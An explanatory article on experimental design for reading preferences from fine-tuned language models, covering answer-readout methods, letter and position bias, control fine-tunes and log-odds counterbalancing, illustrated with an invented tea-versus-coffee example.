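# Control baselines and answer bias in experiments that fine-tune language models and compare their preferences

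## Reading a preference from a fine-tuned model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can change those probabilities by training the model further on chosen texts, which is called fine-tuning. In one common kind of experiment, they then ask the model questions with a fixed set of answers, such as which of two drinks it prefers. They compare its choices with those of the original model or of a copy trained on something else. If the fine-tuned model chooses what its texts favour more often than the comparison model does, they conclude that it has learned a preference. Here "preference" means a consistent tendency in the model's choices, whether or not the model experiences liking.

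Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences, most of them unrelated to animals. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on the paraphrases and asked the copy for its favourite animal. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from a single belief about the self ("worthless", say, or "capable"). The models then chose among six replies to new situations. In both experiments, choices shifted toward the trained animal or belief, strongly in some cases. How much of that shift counts as learning depends on how the experimenters read the choice and what they compare it with.

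### Fine-tuning, adapters and seeds

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, sets them using a very large general collection of text. Fine-tuning starts from those values and changes them in small steps to make the new texts more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. This takes a lot of storage, because each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 would need its own 175 billion weights, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *LoRA*.

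Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an alternative to full fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Where the model has a weight matrix W of size d × k, LoRA uses W + BA, with B of size d × r and A of size r × k, and r much smaller than d or k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, the value Wu and colleagues used, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Matrix A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the adapter changes nothing. Every adapted copy therefore starts with exactly the same behaviour as the original model, which is convenient for an experiment that compares copies. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the adapter covers the right layers. Adapters on the attention layers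 alone did worse, even with the same number of trained weights, so two copies with adapters on different layers differ in more than their training texts.

Fine-tuning results depend partly on chance, through the seed that starts a program's random-number generator. In a LoRA run, the seed sets the starting values of A and the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same texts and settings but different seeds produce different models, sometimes very different ones. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new training corpora to improve a disappointing score. They then repeated one run with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread of 7.7 points was larger than any of the differences between corpora and recipes they had been trying to interpret.

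The size of this noise depends on what is measured. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that, over five seeds, the variance in accuracy was 18.22 on one language-understanding task (a standard deviation of about 4.3 points) and 0.07 on another. No seed was best on every task. Wu and colleagues had steadier results with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, where three seeds gave average shifts toward the trained belief of 23.3, 22.2 and 20.6 points. An experimenter can't tell from a single run how much the results would vary across seeds.

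### Three ways to read a choice

The method that takes the least compute is to read the probability of an answer letter. The experimenter writes out the question, lists the options as "A." and "B.", and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The model produces a probability for every token that could follow. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a procedure in which the experimenter keeps only the probabilities of the letters and divides each by their sum. If "A" has probability 0.41 and "B" has 0.09, option A gets 0.41/0.50, or 82%. Some studies keep this distribution, while others take the more probable letter as the answer, which *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) calls the first-token readout.

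One problem with reading a preference from the probabilities of answer letters is that the model might not have begun its reply with a letter. It might have written a sentence or declined to answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the text that instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) wrote, and found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented the text and were more biased toward particular options.

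A second method scores the text of each option. In its plainest form, the cloze formulation, the prompt holds only the question, and the experimenter computes how probable the model finds each option as a continuation. Without letters, and with the other options out of sight, the answer cannot depend on either labels or order. Length becomes the problem. The log-likelihood of an option is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, each of them zero or negative, so, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, explain, every additional token lowers the total and short options gain an advantage. The usual remedy is to divide by length:

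score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the option and each p is the probability of one token given everything before it. Suppose one option has three tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has a single token with probability 0.2. Their summed log probabilities are −2.08 and −1.61, so the short option scores higher. Dividing each sum by n gives −0.69 and −1.61, so the long option scores higher. Wu and colleagues took the reply with the highest length-normalised score as the model's choice.

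Even after dividing by length, some texts score highly because they are probable whatever the question. This matters for fine-tuning because training can make a phrase more likely everywhere, which raises its score for reasons unrelated to the choice being tested. Wu and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the score each reply received after a neutral prompt, "Say something." In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift toward the trained belief then fell from more than 20 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to that belief. They take this to mean that the instilled belief operates largely independently of the situation. The same result could also be described as a general tendency to produce certain kinds of sentence, and the subtraction alone does not show which description is better.

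The third method counts answers in text the model generates. Gisler and colleagues asked each model 50 questions, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", and sampled 200 answers to each at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The preference rate was the share of answers containing the animal's name, averaged over the questions. This method works even when a company withholds its model's probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, used likelihoods for open models and generated text for closed ones for that reason. Open questions like these avoid bias from a list of options, but sampling does not prevent that bias when the prompt contains a list.

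One might hope that the choice of method hardly matters. It can decide the result. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared models before and after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. The intervention differs from fine-tuning, but the comparison has the same form: one model, before and after, on identical questions. For one model and one test they found these changes in accuracy:

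| Readout | Change after 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|
| Option text, averaged over tokens | +9.8 points |
| Option text, summed over tokens | +0.8 points |
| Letter, options in their original order | −13.6 points |
| Letter, averaged over two orders | −7.3 points |

All but the +0.8 were statistically significant. An experimenter with only one of these readouts would have reported a clear gain, no effect or a clear loss, depending on which one.

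Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting a closed answer to attitude questions. They asked each question with its options in two orders, and with and without letter-style labels, then measured agreement between the answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, while letting the model answer freely and then classify its own answer scored 0.76. In models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, first-token probabilities did better, at 0.34 against 0.20, but both scores are low.

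### Log-odds

Changes in percentages are awkward to compare because percentages can't go below 0% or above 100%. Researchers therefore often convert a probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. A rise from 50% to 60% takes the log-odds from 0 to 0.41. A rise from 89% to 99% is also ten points, but it takes the log-odds from 2.09 to 4.60, a change about six times as large, and the odds in favour from roughly 8:1 to 99:1.

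Log-odds also suit the letter readout. With two options, the log-odds of A equal ln P(A) − ln P(B), so a constant bias toward the letter A adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question, whatever the options contain. Abbas and colleagues used this additivity on yes-or-no questions, where one small model seemed much worse calibrated after quantization (its confidence matched its accuracy less well). Its share of "Yes" answers had dropped from 58% to 19%, and the apparent loss of calibration disappeared when they corrected for this by adding a single constant to the log-odds. An experimenter who applies such a correction to a letter bias has to check the assumption that the bias is constant across questions.

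### The tea example

In an invented experiment, researchers fine-tune a model on several hundred texts that praise tea. They then ask the model which drink it prefers, "A. tea, B. coffee", and it answers tea 82% of the time, a log-odds of 1.52. Did the texts teach it to prefer tea?

A model that prefers tea after fine-tuning may have preferred it before. Models already have marked leanings from their earlier training. Before any fine-tuning by Gisler and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nano named the dolphin in 31.8% of its answers and the eagle in 14.0%. Such leanings can also persist through later training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on its own instruction data and on the other's, then tested the results for 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision when only the wording changes. Models with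 the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

The model may instead choose tea because it favours the letter A or whichever option comes first. Models often have both biases before fine-tuning. Tea is labelled A and listed first, so the answer to this question cannot show whether the model prefers tea or has a habit of answering A.

A third possibility is that any similar fine-tuning would have moved the figure. Cheerful texts about bicycles, for example, might also have raised it. This general training effect can be large. After Wu and colleagues trained three models on emotionally neutral replies, the models chose "worthy" replies 13.9 to 24.4 points more often, although the neutral replies expressed no such belief. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful than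 the base model in every case. One small model trained on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, ended with a harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed.

Finally, the texts may have taught the model to prefer tea. The part of the 82% that results from this, if any, is the learned preference. All four explanations could be true at once, each accounting for part of the figure.

Experimenters compare three conditions, or arms, to separate a learned preference from other causes of the answer "A. tea". The untrained model, meaning the model before this fine-tuning, shows how much it already leaned toward that answer. The control fine-tune, a copy trained by the same procedure on texts that don't praise tea, shows how far the training itself moves the answer. A learned preference would appear as a difference between the trained arm, the copy fine-tuned on the tea texts, and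 the other two.

Gisler and colleagues used all three. When the training sentences disparaged dolphins, the untrained model named the dolphin 31.8% of the time and the control 34.4%, a difference well within chance. The copy trained on a dolphin-lover's paraphrases of those sentences named it 18.1 points more often than the control. The control mattered more for Wu and colleagues. Their "worthy" models exceeded the neutral ones by only 5.0 to 16.7 points, so a comparison with the untrained model alone would have attributed to the belief a good deal of change that neutral training also produced.

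When the question offers "A. tea, B. coffee", the experimenters can't tell from any single arm whether a model prefers tea or tends to answer A. To separate the two, they must also ask "A. coffee, B. tea" in every arm.

### Why preference questions are more exposed than factual ones

Answer bias is easy to detect in a factual test because the correct answers are known. Abbas and colleagues used a test in which the model chooses between a correct answer and an invented one, with the correct answer always listed first. The smallest model they studied, SmolLM2-135M, scored 97.5% in this order and 0.5% with the options reversed, because it almost always chose the first option. When scored on the option texts alone, it got 47.6%, about what guessing would give.

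If the correct answers were replaced with "tea", the same model would show an overwhelming preference for tea, and the result would not look wrong, because 97.5% is a possible strength of preference. Even an uneven count of letters does little to prove bias when the options appear in only one order, since the model may favour the content of option A. Ok and colleagues distinguish bias statistics that need a correct answer, such as how far accuracy varies with the letter that holds it, from those that need only the model's choices, such as how often it switches to different content when the options are reordered. Preference questions have no correct answer, so only the second kind can be used, and it requires asking each question more than once.

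Answer bias appeared early in surveys of models' opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census questionnaire on topics such as sex, income and health insurance. All the models were substantially biased toward answering A. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could change GPT-2's answers from overrepresenting men to overrepresenting women. When the researchers averaged over the possible answer orders, the base models (those without instruction tuning) chose each answer about equally often, as if at random.

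Comparing arms only partly protects against answer bias, because training can change the bias. Abbas and colleagues write a measured change as the true change plus any change in the instrument's error. For a yes-or-no outcome, an error that stays the same before and after can shrink a real effect but cannot create or reverse one, whereas an error that the intervention changes can do both. If training on the tea texts also strengthens the model's lean toward A, the extra A answers to "A. tea, B. coffee" will look like a preference for tea, and there is no answer key to reveal the mistake.

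## Letter and position biases before fine-tuning

Letter bias is a tendency to choose a particular letter, such as A, regardless of the text beside it, and position bias is a tendency to choose the option in a particular place, such as first. A model that answers "A. tea" out of habit may have either bias. An ordinary list can't be used to distinguish them because its first option is always A, so researchers had to change which letters appeared in which positions.

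### Separating letters from positions

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In one check, they drew 1,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 250 correct answers at each letter. Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, favored C, choosing it 32.3% of the time and A 22.5%.

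Biases of this size can change how models rank. Llama-30B answered 53.1% of MMLU questions correctly with the answer options in their original order. When the researchers moved every correct answer to A, its score rose to 68.2%, ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 65.3% in the same condition. With every correct answer at D, it fell to 41.2%. Falcon-40B-Instruct, another open model, scored higher with the correct answers at D (69.1%) than at A (38.3%).

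Zheng and colleagues ran two ablations to find the cause of the bias. In each, they removed one suspected cause and checked whether the bias remained. They measured bias by the recall spread. To compute it, they found the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct answer was A, then did the same for each other letter, and took the standard deviation of those accuracies.

The first ablation shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom and each letter appeared in every position. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured only a position in the list, all four letters would have benefited equally and the differences between them would have disappeared. The recall spread on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1, so most of the bias came from the letters, not their positions. Shuffling also lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%, probably because such lists look odd.

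In the second ablation, the options had no letters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the one it chose. Without letters, any remaining unevenness had to come from position. The spread fell to 1.0, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 66.7%.

The two results agree for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across the 20 models, removing the letters lowered the spread by 6.4 points on average, but in some models a good deal of bias remained or even grew:

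| Model | Recall spread with letters | Without letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the letter and position biases partly cancelled each other in the two Llama-2 models. They conclude that letter bias is the main cause and that position bias exists but is irregular. That seems right for the models they tested, with one reservation about the open ones. Without letters there are no letter probabilities to read, so for those models the researchers scored the text of each option instead. The two columns therefore differ in both labels and readout, and changing the readout alone can alter a result considerably.

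### Current models

Answer bias has outlived the models of 2023. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answers to the MMLU questions at each of the four positions in turn and recorded the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. Their lists always ran from A to D, so the gap combines letter and position bias. These are some of their figures, in percentage points:

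| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The smallest model has the widest gap, but among the others the direct answers show no steady trend with size. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, both have wider gaps than Qwen3-8B. These results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are much less biased. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) found that, in four models, higher accuracy did not consistently come with lower sensitivity to order. An experimenter who reads a large, capable model's answers directly still has to check them for bias.

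The gap also varies by language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic.

The direction of the bias differs between models and can change as the list of options gets longer. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama series and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. With five options, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned toward the end of the list instead. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models on lists of up to 160 candidates and found that their choices moved steadily toward the front as the list grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly.

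### Nonsense questions and the effect of examples

Researchers often put a few solved examples before a question to show a model the format. The answers in those examples can themselves bias the model toward a particular letter. In the table above, adding five examples widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-30B was biased against C without examples and toward it with five.

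Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, isolated this effect with 1,000 meaningless questions made of random words, each with four options. They picked one option at random as "correct" and put five solved examples of the same kind before each question. A model can score above 25% on such a test only by luck or by using a shortcut.

When the "correct" answers were placed at random, all 13 open models scored about 25%. The researchers then put every correct answer in the same position, in both the examples and the test questions, and repeated this for each position. Some models now scored above 95%. For example, after five examples whose answer was A, they answered A again. The written reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred directly to the answers in the examples.

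A built-in bias toward a letter can't produce these scores. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time, whatever the question. It scores 70% when the correct answers are all moved to A and 10% when they are moved to any other letter, which averages 25% over the four letters. Any fixed bias gives the same average because the four shares add up to 100%. In the experiment, every model averaged at least 40% over the moved answers, so all of them were picking up the pattern in the examples. The 25% scores under random placement don't show that the models were free of letter bias, because a model that always answered A would also have scored 25%.

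Nowak and colleagues also separately varied the option labels (letters or identical dashes) and the form of the reply (a letter or the full text of the choice). When the labels and replies were both letters, no model came near chance. Replacing the letters in the list with dashes moved results somewhat closer to chance. Keeping the letters but asking for the full text helped more, and brought six of the 13 models close to 25% on average. With dashes and full-text replies, eight models averaged 25%, though Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above it.

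The reply a model had to write therefore mattered more than the labels it read. This fits Zheng and colleagues' account of letter bias, in which the model assigns extra probability to certain letters as outputs. It also suggests that their second ablation worked largely by changing the reply. However, Nowak and colleagues measured the copying of examples, which may not behave like a built-in letter bias.

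The safest prompt for a preference experiment has no solved examples. If the format requires them, their answers should be spread evenly across the answer letters, and every arm should use the same examples.

### Uncertain models and close options

Answer bias shows most when a model has little other basis for choosing. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) gave five models two-option questions in Italian at three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions came with a passage containing the answer, and the middle level left the passage out. At the hardest level, both options were irrelevant to the question, and the researchers treated one as the target.

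They added two sets of judgments in English. WebGPT asks which of two answers to a question is more useful, and Winning Arguments asks which of two replies in an online debate changed the original poster's mind. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often two of the models chose the target option:

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B, target first | Llama-3.1-8B, target second | Phi-4, target first | Phi-4, target second |
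|---|---|---|---|---|
| With passage | 94.0% | 84.6% | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| Without passage | 66.2% | 28.8% | 63.7% | 76.1% |
| Both options irrelevant | 64.8% | 10.8% | 70.5% | 28.8% |
| WebGPT | 83.7% | 37.2% | 78.8% | 50.5% |
| Winning Arguments | 41.1% | 75.8% | 17.8% | 82.0% |

Up to 27% of Llama's replies in the second and third rows were invalid, which probably lowers its figures there. Order still clearly mattered more when the evidence was removed or the question called for judgment. The difference was often 30 points or more in those cases, compared with one point for Phi-4 and nine for Llama when they had a passage to rely on.

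Part of this growth may come from measuring the bias in percentages. Suppose a model has a constant bias toward the first option, worth 0.5 in log-odds. If it has no preference between tea and coffee, it chooses tea 62% of the time when tea comes first and 38% when tea comes second. If it favours tea by 3 in log-odds, the figures are 97% and 92%. The same bias produces a gap of 24 points in the first case and 5 in the second. When the experimenter records only the most probable answer, swapping the order changes the choice whenever the bias is larger than the preference.

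Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found much the same in choices with no correct answer. They asked twelve models to choose from menus of investments that differed in expected return and risk. Moving an option within the menu could change how strongly a model preferred it, but the ranking of the options stayed fairly stable. The move changed the model's choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

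The bias evidently depends on the kind of question as well as on the model. Phi-4 favoured the second option when the passage was missing and the first when both options were irrelevant. In Winning Arguments, all five models favoured the second option, including some that strongly favoured the first in WebGPT. A constant bias can't fully explain these reversals, because adding a fixed number to the log-odds would always shift the preference in the same direction.

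Labruna and colleagues say their results challenge the view that position matters less than letters. Their design can't show which matters more, because the first option always had the letter A in the Italian questions and in WebGPT. They also say the bias grows exponentially, but they can't establish this from three levels of difficulty with no numerical scale.

Models that judge other models' answers also show position bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had twelve commercial models compare pairs of answers in both orders, in more than 100,000 evaluations. The models mostly gave the same verdict on the prompts that were repeated unchanged, so random variation alone does not explain why verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Verdicts were least consistent when the two answers were close in quality.

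That last finding follows partly from the method. Shi and colleagues measured closeness by how often the judges preferred one side, and counted every reversed verdict as half a win for each. Reversals therefore pull the win rate toward 50%, which they define as equal quality. If half of the verdicts reverse, the win rate can't go above 75%, however good one side is. The link between close options and order effects is plausible and agrees with the other evidence, but this correlation overstates the support for it.

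On questions of taste or value, a model has no passage to consult or fact to recall, so a moderate bias can decide its answer unless it already has a strong preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed models' choices between texts such as product descriptions and film summaries. The order of the texts decided the choice on 8% to 84% of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. The rate at which a model chose the first text ranged from 11% to 92%.

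This is a problem for experiments like the tea example. Researchers often choose topics on which the model has no strong view before fine-tuning, so that training can shift its answers. On those topics, the model's initial answers depend most on the letters and order of the options.

### Disputed causes

One explanation for letter bias is how often each letter appears in the training text. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example that "A" may occur more often in English than "D". Its own test, which moved the correct answers around, found a slightly different pattern, in which some models avoided D without favouring A. Answer keys could also contribute if, for example, C is correct more often than the other letters in exams in the training data.

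Models reproduce uneven answer keys when they write questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all used D too rarely. If developers train later models on such questions, the imbalance could carry over.

Zheng and colleagues found that training data alone doesn't fully explain the letter bias. Llama models of different sizes learned from the same data, yet their biases followed no common pattern. Each model's bias was fairly stable, though. Llama-30B favoured A and B across subjects, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured B and C. They speculate that the bias comes from an interaction between the training data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings. If so, the letter a model favours is close to an accident of its training run,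 which would explain why models differ so much and why nobody has found a rule that predicts the favourite.

A third explanation is that models fall back on position when they are uncertain. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests models for human illusions about the passage of time, reports that the smallest model in each open family had the largest positional bias when choosing among four answers. It suggests that models may pick by position as a rule of thumb when no answer is clear. Consistent with this, when Zheng and colleagues corrected for letter bias with a method called PriDe, the answers that changed were usually ones in which the model had low confidence.

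These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Uncertainty can explain when a bias decides the answer, but not why the bias favours C over A. That explanation has to come from the training data, chance effects in a particular run, or both. Models may also learn order preferences from the data that are unrelated to letters. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models favour the second of two debate replies because, in online arguments, the stronger point often comes as a rebuttal. They did not test this, but it would explain why the direction of the bias changed with the material.

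An experimenter can't correct for one model's letter or position bias using an estimate from another model, even a closely related one. An estimate from factual questions may also be wrong for questions of taste asked of the same model.

### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Telling a model to be fair does little to reduce its bias. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, the recall spread rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC, a set of school science questions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, where GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time. Only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias.

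Step-by-step reasoning has worked better, at least in more recent tests. In 2023 it barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose spread fell from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and did not improve on ARC. When Li and colleagues added the phrase "Let's think step by step" to their English prompts, the gap between positions shrank in six of eight models. It stayed the same in GPT-5.2 and grew in DeepSeek-V3.2, both of which had small gaps to begin with. With DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode on, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, its accuracy became nearly uniform across positions, and Li and colleagues describe such models as almost immune to position bias.

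That description rests on factual questions, where reasoning can help by finding the correct answer. A model that works out that the answer is 42 will choose 42 wherever it appears in the list. A choice between tea and coffee has no correct answer to find, so reasoning may leave the model as undecided as before. Results from the judges that Shi and colleagues tested hint at this. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, kept its verdict after a swap in 76% of the comparisons on one benchmark and 84% on the other. GPT-4, which does not reason at length before answering, kept its verdict in 82% and 83%.

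With a first-token readout, the model cannot reason before answering, so the direct-answer figures are the relevant ones for that method.

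## How an existing bias passes for a learned preference

In the invented tea experiment, the fine-tuned model answered tea 82% of the time when the question read "A. tea, B. coffee". Simple algebra separates the possible causes of that figure and shows which comparison removes each one.

### A model with two options

Let v be the untrained model's content preference for tea, in log-odds, and let b be its answer bias toward A. When tea stands at A, the bias works in tea's favour. When tea stands at B, the same bias works for coffee:

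log-odds of tea at A = v + b

log-odds of tea at B = v − b

A is always the first option here, so b combines letter bias and position bias.

Fine-tuning can change both quantities. The content preference becomes v + g + t, where g is the general training effect and t the learned preference. The answer bias becomes b + d, where d is the change that training made to it:

log-odds of tea at A = (v + g + t) + (b + d)

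log-odds of tea at B = (v + g + t) − (b + d)

Suppose that the untrained model has no preference between the drinks (v = 0) but leans toward answering A (b = 1). With tea at A, its log-odds are 1, so it answers tea 73% of the time. The model learns nothing about tea from the tea texts, and fine-tuning has no general effect on the choice either (g = t = 0), but it increases the lean toward A by d = 0.5. The log-odds rise to 1.5, so the model answers tea 82% of the time.

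An experimenter who always lists tea at A sees a rise of nine points, on the topic of the training texts and in the direction they favour. Asking a thousand more questions in the same format would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Reversing the options exposes the error:

| What training changed | Tea at A | Tea at B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 73% | 27% |
| Answer bias, by 0.5 | 82% | 18% |
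| Preference for tea, by 0.5 | 82% | 38% |

A stronger preference for tea raises both figures. A stronger answer bias raises one and lowers the other.

### What each comparison removes

With both orders in hand, the experimenter can average the two log-odds, which leaves v + g + t, or take half their difference, which leaves b + d. Counterbalancing therefore removes the answer bias, including any change in it, but can't show where the remaining preference came from. For that, the experimenter needs the other arms. In the table, d′ stands for the change in answer bias in the control fine-tune:

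| Comparison | Tea always at A | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Trained arm alone | v + g + t + b + d | v + g + t |
| Trained arm minus untrained model | g + t + d | g + t |
| Trained arm minus control fine-tune | t + d − d′ | t |

Subtracting the untrained model removes v and b, the leanings it had before training. The v term is easy to underrate because a fine-tuned model can very consistently give an answer it already favoured. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compared pretrained models' favourite answers with those of the same models after supervised fine-tuning. The two favourites matched in 20.7% of prompt families for the shallowest biases and in 62.3% for the deepest, which survived rewording of the prompt. A firm preference after training is therefore more likely than a weak one to have existed before it.

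Subtracting the control also removes g, if the control's training is similar enough to the trained arm's to have the same general effect. When tea is always option A, subtracting the control removes the change in answer bias only if d and d′ are equal. If the control texts strengthen the lean toward A by 0.1 and the tea texts strengthen it by 0.5, the control answers tea 75% of the time and the trained arm 82%. That seven-point gap would look like a learned preference even in an experiment with both a baseline and a control.

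### Where the model can fail

The equations always fit a single question, because v can be set to the average of the log-odds from the two orders and b to half their difference. An experimenter makes assumptions when they apply a value of b from one question to another, add up the effects of training, or take the average to be what the model would choose if the options had no letters or order.

An estimate of b from one set of questions may not apply to another. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's letter bias was only moderately similar from one subject domain to another. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats several political science studies with language models, had one model compare pairs of statements in both orders. In one study the model favored the second statement by an average of 0.036 on the probability scale, and in another it had almost no average bias (0.003). Yet reordering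 changed about as many choices in both studies, 8.8% and 8.5%, while repeating identical requests changed only 1.4%. An average bias near zero can hide biases that point in different directions on different questions. Counterbalancing every question cancels each question's own b, whereas subtracting one constant from all of them does not.

Training may also multiply log-odds instead of adding to them. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model more confident, so that all its log-odds grow by half. If the model already slightly preferred tea, with log-odds of 0.4, the log-odds become 0.6 and the counterbalanced figure rises from 60% to 65%, although the model learned nothing about tea. A control fine-tune removes this effect only if it raises confidence equally, which can depend on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that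 direct preference optimization, which trains a model to rate a chosen answer above a rejected one, made answers highly confident regardless of the mixture of opinions in the training data.

The bias also cancels only in log-odds, not in percentages. A model with v = 1 and no answer bias would choose tea 73% of the time. With a very strong bias of b = 4, the same model would choose tea 99% of the time when tea is option A and 5% when it is option B. The average is 52%, so an experimenter who averages percentages would conclude that the model has almost no preference. If fine-tuning increases b, the averaged percentages can make an unchanged preference look weaker.

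Recording only the most probable answer loses more information. If a model chooses the same letter in both orders (a position lock), we can conclude only that its preference is weaker than its bias. A strong preference can also hide the bias completely. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options changed frontier models' results on only 0.5% to 6.2% of law school admission test questions. A model could pass that check and still have enough bias to determine its answer when its preference is weak, as it might be between tea and coffee.

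### A census questionnaire put to 43 models

The survey study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shows how much of an apparent opinion can be answer bias. Earlier researchers, including Santurkar and colleagues in 2023, had given language models opinion polls and compared their answers with those of demographic groups to find out whose views the models represented. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the same method to 25 census questions, using the answers of about 3.2 million people as a reference.

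They first asked the questions with the answers in the census order and measured the entropy of each model's answers. Entropy here is 1 when a model gives every option the same probability and 0 when one option gets all of it. The entropy of people's answers varies greatly with the question. The population divides almost evenly between male and female, but most respondents answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Within any one model, entropy varied much less from question to question. It depended mainly on the model's size, which suggested that the content of the questions had little influence on the answers.

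The researchers then asked each question with its answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, but kept the letters in alphabetical order. They defined A-bias as the average probability of answering A minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. Since every answer appears at A equally often, a model without answer bias scores zero. The untrained model in the tea example, with v = 0 and b = 1, would score 23 points. All 43 models showed the bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

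For five families of base models, they also shuffled the letters separately from the positions. Letter bias and position bias both appeared on most questions, and letter bias was more common. To test whether models favor A because it often begins an English sentence, they replaced the letter B with I, an even more common opening word, and the small models leaned toward I instead of A. When they used less conspicuous letters such as R, S and N, letter bias became somewhat less common but position bias grew considerably, so choosing neutral labels may replace one bias with another.

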